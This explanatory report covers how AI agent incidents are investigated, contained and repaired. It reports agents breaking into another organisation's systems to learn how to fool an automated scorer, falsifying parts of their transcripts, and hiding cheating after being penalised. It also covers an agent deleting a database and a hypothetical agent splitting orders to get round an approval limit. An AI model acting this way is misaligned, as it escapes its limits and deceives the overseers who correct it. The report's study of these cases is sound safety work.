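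The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, although it can be incomplete. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study of newer models, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so the figures may no longer hold. Developers can also make the problem worse by penalising a model for reasoning about cheating. In research cited by Ezell and colleagues, this led a model to hide its intentions and continue cheating.

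Investigators can test an explanation of an agent's behavior by rerunning the agent. To test whether the empty query results set off the Replit deletion, for example, they could restore the agent to the moment before it received them, run it several hundred times with empty results and several hundred times with normal ones, and compare how often it deletes the database. This kind of test is impossible with a nurse, and it works with an agent only if investigators still have the same model, the same inputs and a safe copy of the tools.

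### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

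OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the continuing compromise of its own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident.

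In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the inquiry covered contextual factors and cognitive errors but few system factors. It also didn't cover why staff who saw the early warnings let the work continue, which a hospital team would probably ask about first. OpenAI addressed some of this in its own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication and didn't check.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for more, and by the third visit they had transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that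 had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main period.

The fuller set considerably changed Wijk and colleagues' account. For example, they had thought a recurring term on the board was a stage in a joint project, but it was an agent's name. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published version would have contained that mistake and probably others.

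Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could fool it. This corrected a common explanation, reported by The Decoder among others, that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible to complete in the permitted way. Wijk and colleagues' explanation gives a company reason to remove impossible tasks and watch for attempts to deceive the scorer, whereas the earlier one might have led it only to hide the solutions better.

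The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test their explanations by experiment. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said it had removed nothing important apart from the cuts they noted in the text.

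Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and they say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and consider the inquiry an excellent precedent, particularly because OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way.

### Evidence that the agents had changed

The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases they found were small and easy to spot, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. But more careful falsification would have been harder to find, so the other 93% may not be completely accurate.

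Computer security is better prepared than medicine for evidence that has been tampered with. Security investigators expect an intruder to alter logs, so they try to send copies to a separate machine as events happen and then compare those copies with records from elsewhere. Hospital reviewers know that staff occasionally change a patient's notes, but they rarely begin by asking whether the notes are genuine.

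An agent's log should come from software the agent can't change, and somebody should compare it with another organisation's records. In the shop's case, if the payment company's login history showed a login at 14:10 that was missing from the agent's log, the shop would know not to rely on that log. In July, Hugging Face's records provided a similar check on OpenAI's.

The investigators' AI assistants were another possible source of error. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the analysis, noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They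 think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Future investigators could give the same transcripts to a model from a different developer and check where the two models disagree. They could also plant known events in the files to measure how many the model misses. A developer might object to showing its models' reasoning to a rival's system, but investigators could run a downloadable model on the developer's own computers.

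### The critics' case, and who should lead

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and respect the three investigators. But they object that OpenAI, which built the models, chose the investigators, decided what they saw, and will decide what to do next. Cotra has similarly said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

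SE Gyges (2026) wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in response to Anthropic's plan to give METR continuing access. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

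The point about authority is hard to answer, but the point about social ties is harder to act on. Few people can interpret thousands of pages of a model's reasoning, and many of them have worked with or lived near the people they would investigate. The NTSB's party system offers a way around this. The developer's engineers could help establish the facts, while permanent staff without such ties wrote the conclusions.

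Voluntary access has improved since August. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was studying how fast AI is speeding up research, not investigating an incident, and it could still publish its main conclusions. But a victim of an incident would also need the evidence to check an investigator's reasoning.

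The organisations involved can investigate most incidents without a national board. If a shop's agent cancels three timber deliveries, the shop and the developer can investigate together and let the supplier check their account against its own records. Outsiders should lead when an agent has broken into another organisation, when staff ignored earlier warnings, or when the developer's logs may be unreliable. In those cases the developer has a strong interest in the findings, so investigators shouldn't rely on its account alone.

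An outside body would have to work faster than crash investigators, whose final reports often take a year or more. By then a developer may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and The Decoder reports that METR also favours narrow early findings followed by a longer inquiry. METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour and run every model involved. To run a withdrawn model, an outside body would need the legal power to make the developer preserve it and let investigators test it.

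## How is a misbehaving agent stopped and repaired?

A company usually has to stop a misbehaving agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved. Finding the cause can take weeks, so Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan covers what to do with the system until the cause is found.

Suppose the furniture shop has a second agent, which buys timber and fittings through an online ordering platform. A manager must approve any order above £500. On Monday morning a clerk finds nine orders for oak, each just under £500, all placed within four minutes on Sunday night. The agent had asked for approval of a £4,400 order, received no answer and split the order. The same thing has happened at seven other businesses on the platform, but none of them knows about the others.

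### The first hour

The clerk should pause the agent first. That stops it from choosing new actions, but queued orders may still go out and any sub-agents may keep working, so she should also cancel the agent's login and payment card. Cancelling the login is easy if the agent has its own, but if it shares the manager's, the manager is locked out too.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. This makes sense before wiping an agent's memory, but here it would give the agent time to buy more oak. Cancelling a login destroys no evidence, so the shop can cut off access first and copy the records right after.

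The platform can cancel any orders it hasn't yet sent to suppliers. The shop has to phone suppliers about the rest, and a sawmill that has already cut the oak may refuse. A person should decide which orders to cancel, because an agent told to clean up might cancel legitimate ones too.

| Step | Shop (deployer) | Model's developer | Ordering platform (tool provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops its own agent | Can suspend one customer's access or the whole model | Can refuse orders from agents |
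| Revoke access | Cancels the agent's login and card | Can cancel the shop's key to the model | Ends sessions that are still open |
| Preserve records | Saves instructions, permissions and memory | Saves inputs, outputs and the model version | Saves orders and approval requests |
| Undo | Asks suppliers to cancel | Can do little | Cancels unsent orders |
| Warn others | Reports to the developer and the platform | Warns customers whose agents buy things | Warns customers who use the approval tool |
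| Find the cause | Explains what it wanted | Reruns the model | Checks recent changes to its tools |
| Repair | Changes instructions and permissions | Adds filters, retrains, reverts or withdraws the model | Changes the tool and its limits |
| Test and resume | Tries its own typical orders | Tests the model many times | Tests that its limits hold |

Some damage is easier to undo if the companies plan for it. According to TinyFish, the guidance on agents from six national cyber agencies puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The platform could follow this advice by holding each order an agent places for a few hours before sending it to the supplier. Deliveries would be slightly slower, but with that delay the clerk could have cancelled all nine orders with a click.

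### How much to shut down

Once the shop reports the problem, the platform can search its records for split orders and find the other seven businesses. The platform and the developer then have to decide how much to switch off.

Suppose 50,000 businesses use the model and 300 of them let it buy things on this platform. The unapproved orders cost those 300 businesses £20,000 a day between them. If the average business loses £20 a day in staff time without the model, withdrawing it would cost £1 million a day, 50 times the harm it prevents. If the platform instead refuses all orders from agents, the 300 businesses have to order by hand. At £60 a day each, that costs £18,000 a day, so it is barely worth doing. Refusing only the orders that lack a manager's required approval would cost much less.

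Some users would lose far more than the average from a shutdown. A clinic that uses the same model to sort urgent messages may have nobody to take over, and it has no say in the decision. But a narrow block leaves the model's tendency in place everywhere else. If the developer had evidence that the model also got around approvals for medicines, a full shutdown could be justified even if it cost £1 million a day.

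Users can also depend on one particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Withdrawing an open-weight model is harder still, since the developer can't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

### What the Coalition for Secure AI's framework covers

The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment steps to the type of system. If a model has a memory, responders reset the memory and isolate the session. If it looks up documents, they quarantine the sources, and if it is an agent, they disable its tools and tighten its permissions. They then remove the cause from the data, the model, the deployment (such as its prompts) or the output. They restore service in phases, with closer monitoring and approval from leaders at the main stages.

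These steps would help the shop, but most of the framework's detail concerns attacks, including all six of its sample playbooks and all five of its case studies. It covers "Rogue Agentic AI" in one table row, with the example of an agent that closes a curtain because the user said "thanks". To verify a repair, the framework recommends penetration tests, attempts to repeat the attack, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The shop has no attack to repeat, and the framework doesn't specify how many clean runs would be enough.

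The framework also fits one organisation better than several. In its sample chart of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer does it. In the shop's case, those people would work for the developer, which hadn't noticed the problem. The framework does divide duties between AI providers and their customers. But it makes the customers responsible for detecting incidents, and none of the eight businesses could have seen that the other seven had the same problem.

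### Automatic responses

The shop's agent finished its nine orders hours before anyone looked. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested whether software could respond within seconds.

AIR (Agent Incident Response) checks an agent's work after each step, using rules written in plain English. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers the check, the incident to look for and how to respond. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. The agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. It then abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

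Xiao and colleagues tried this on three agents, all running GPT-5. A code agent attempted 750 risky programming tasks. An embodied agent attempted 250 hazardous tasks in a simulated environment, such as pouring coffee onto a television that was switched on. A computer-use agent attempted 210 risky tasks in a web browser, such as following the instructions in a phishing email. The agents refused or failed many of the tasks, so Xiao and colleagues counted only those that led to an incident. They judged the outcomes by hand.

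| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Damage repaired | Recurrence blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 of the repairable incidents | 535 (94%) |
| Embodied | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Computer-use | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only seven of 25 types of incident. Xiao and colleagues treated the other 18 types as irreversible, and these made up 445 of the 567 incidents (78%). For example, no rule can retrieve a file that the agent has posted online. Some of these classifications are debatable, since the agent could presumably rewrite faulty code.

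Detection took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repair took another 11 to 26. The checks added 44% to the time for safe embodied tasks and 40% for safe browser tasks. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the computer-use agent completed only eight of its 35 safe tasks.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of tasks three times and let AIR add or refine its blocking rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to six to zero for the code agent, from 67 to five to two for the embodied agent, and from eight to one to zero for the computer-use agent. Because the agents repeated the same tasks, these results are better evidence about repeat incidents than about incidents in new situations. The counts also don't show whether the added rules blocked useful work.

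Agents were worse at repairing damage when they had no written steps to follow. When Xiao and colleagues removed those steps from the rules, the success rate fell by 11 percentage points for the embodied agent and 21 for the computer-use agent. Having a model write the rules saves labour, but GPT-5 sometimes wrote impossible steps, such as restoring a deleted file.

The main problem for the shop is that the same agent causes the incident and evaluates it. If the agent doesn't recognize splitting an order as a problem, it may also miss it when checking its work. The platform could run the check instead, but someone would still have to think of the rule in advance. That was easier in the experiments because the test sets came with lists of risks.

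### Six kinds of repair

By Wednesday the companies have found the trigger. A week earlier, the platform had changed its approval tool to return an empty answer after ten minutes instead of waiting for the manager. When the developer reruns the model with empty answers, the model splits the order in 15 of 300 runs (5%).

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | How fast | How far it reaches | What it may break |
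|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Minutes | One agent, or every customer if the developer changes its own standing instructions | The agent may ignore them, or stop to ask too often |
| Narrower permissions | Minutes to hours | One deployer, or everyone on the platform | Legitimate work that needs the access |
| Added filters | Hours to days | Everyone whose requests pass through the filter | Legitimate orders that resemble bad ones |
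| Retraining | Weeks or more | Every customer who moves to the new version | Unrelated behaviour that customers rely on |
| Reverting to an older model | Hours to days | Every customer of the newer model | Newer abilities, and repairs made since the older version |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | Every customer of a hosted model | All the work that depends on it |

Developers can combine these repairs. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly, and then took about a day to restore the previous version of the model.

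Retraining is the only one of the six options that can weaken the tendency while keeping the model in use, so it could help even with tools that nobody has thought to restrict. But a model trained to stop when an approval fails might also stop at harmless errors, so each customer has to check its own tasks again. Reverting to an older model is quicker, but it works only if that model lacks the flaw. In this case a change to the platform triggered the behaviour, so the older model might have split orders too.

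### Software patches and medical recalls

Software makers usually rely on users to install patches, and many users are slow to do it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A developer that hosts its own model avoids this delay because it can change the model for every customer at once.

A faulty repair can spread as quickly as a working one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A developer should therefore try a repair on a small share of customers first, unless the harm is too serious to allow a delay.

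In a medical device recall, the maker may take the device back, repair it where it is, or change its instructions. The FDA puts recalls into three classes according to the danger to health, and the maker often has to check that hospitals received the notice and acted on it. Makers of ordinary software rarely check whether each customer has installed a patch.

Shutting down a widely used model poses the same dilemma as Philips's recall of breathing machines with crumbling foam. Philips told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop using them without consulting a doctor, because stopping could be more dangerous than the foam. In some ventilators, the replacement foam also came loose.

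The developer can change an agent's model centrally, as with a patch, but the shop may be the only one that can remove a password or lower a spending limit. Somebody should contact each of the 300 customers, as in a recall, to confirm that they have made the change.

### Strong and weak actions

Hospitals can judge which repairs are likely to last by using an action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. The National Patient Safety Foundation's guide *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, available from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), sorts actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing.

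Strong actions rely least on people remembering what to do. For example, a hospital can buy tubes that fit only the correct connector. Intermediate actions include checklists, computer alerts and extra staff. Weak actions include training, warning labels, new policies and having one person check another's calculation. IHI accepts that weak actions are often necessary but considers them unlikely to make patients safer on their own. It wants every review to produce at least one strong or intermediate action.

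Hospital investigations seldom recommend strong measures. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded 760 recommendations from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals and found 2% strong, 15% medium and 82% weak. Training and education accounted for 61%.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 Australian investigations of serious harm. It graded each part of a multi-part recommendation separately, and rated 6% of the recommendations strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. Only 61 investigations (20%) made a strong recommendation, and 42 made no recommendations at all.

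A larger review reached a similar figure. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, classified 4,579 recommendations, including the 760 from Hong Kong, and rated 4.9% of them strong. The share is 6.8% without the recommendations that didn't fit the hierarchy.

Independent national investigators don't necessarily do better. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 recommendations from England's national investigation body and found 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong. Investigators said they had softened some recommendations because the recipients called them unachievable. One recipient complained that the investigators had not made a business case. A national body may reasonably recommend a policy and expect hospitals to turn it into something stronger, but the interviews suggest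 that this is difficult.

Calling an action "strong" is a prediction about how well it will work. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* explains that such hierarchies rank controls by their presumed effectiveness. Lea and colleagues found little evidence that investigations or their recommendations had made care safer. The basic reasoning still applies to agents, since a repair is more reliable if it works even when the agent makes the wrong choice.

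| Agent repair | Nearest medical action | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The platform refuses orders that lack a manager's approval | A tube that fits only the correct connector | Strong |
| The agent loses access it doesn't need | Removing a hazard from the ward | Strong |
| The developer withdraws the model | Removing a device from use | Strong, but every user loses the benefits |
| The developer retrains the model | No close match | Intermediate |
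| The developer reverts to an older model | Going back to an earlier device | Intermediate if tests show that the older model lacks the flaw |
| A filter uses a second AI model to judge orders | A computer alert | Intermediate |
| An employee looks over every order | A double check | Weak |
| The shop adds "never split orders" to the instructions | A new policy | Weak |

Retraining a model is a stronger fix than training hospital staff, because staff forget and leave, while every copy of the retrained model has the change. But the model can still occasionally make the wrong choice, and the next version may lose the improvement.

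A strong control also has to limit the right quantity. The £500 approval threshold was already a hard limit, and the agent stayed within it by placing nine smaller orders. The platform should apply the threshold to the total spent with each supplier per day. The shop can add the new instruction on Monday as a stopgap, the platform can change its threshold that week, and the developer can work on the tendency in its next round of training.

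### Has the repair worked?

The developer retrains the model and runs the test again. This time the model splits no orders in 300 runs with empty answers. At the old rate of 5%, a result like that would be almost impossible, so the repair clearly did something. It may not have removed the problem completely. If the model still split one order in 100, the chance of 300 clean runs would be:

$$
0.99^{300} \approx 0.049
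$$

That is just under 5%, so at 95% confidence the developer can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing three by any large number of clean runs gives roughly the highest rate that is still plausible.

The calculation assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Running the same oak order 300 times is weak evidence about orders for hinges or orders from a supplier with a different website. The tests also need to include the trigger. If approvals time out for one order in 50, 300 ordinary orders would include only about six timeouts. The developer avoided this problem by forcing a timeout in every trial. With at most 1% of timeouts causing a split order, this trigger would split at most about one order in 5,000.

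Repeated attempts can make a poor repair look good. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.5% of tests, and the developer keeps making changes that don't affect that rate, running 300 new tests after each. Each set of tests has a 22% chance of showing no misbehavior, so the chance that at least one of five sets shows none is about 70%. The developer should report every attempt and confirm the final version with tests that weren't used during the repair.

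A hard limit is much easier to test. Engineers can try to place an unapproved order by each available route and check that the platform refuses it. The result doesn't depend on what the model does, so a few tests of each route may be enough. Engineers should also place some approved orders, because a platform that refuses every order would pass the tests with unapproved ones.

IHI separates two measures that a company should track after a repair. A process measure shows whether someone made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether the change worked. For the purchasing agent, the process measure could be the share of the 300 customers whose accounts now have the daily limit. The outcome measure could be the number of split orders per 1,000 timeouts. IHI also wants one named person, instead of a committee, to be responsible for each action, and a date set for checking the result.

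The shop can then bring the agent back in stages. In the first week it might buy only screws and glue, up to £100 a day, while the clerk compares its log with the suppliers' records. Each order adds to the evidence, and a mistake costs little. The platform should also record every order it refuses, even though refused orders do the shop no harm. If the agent keeps trying to split orders, the developer will know its retraining hasn't removed the tendency.
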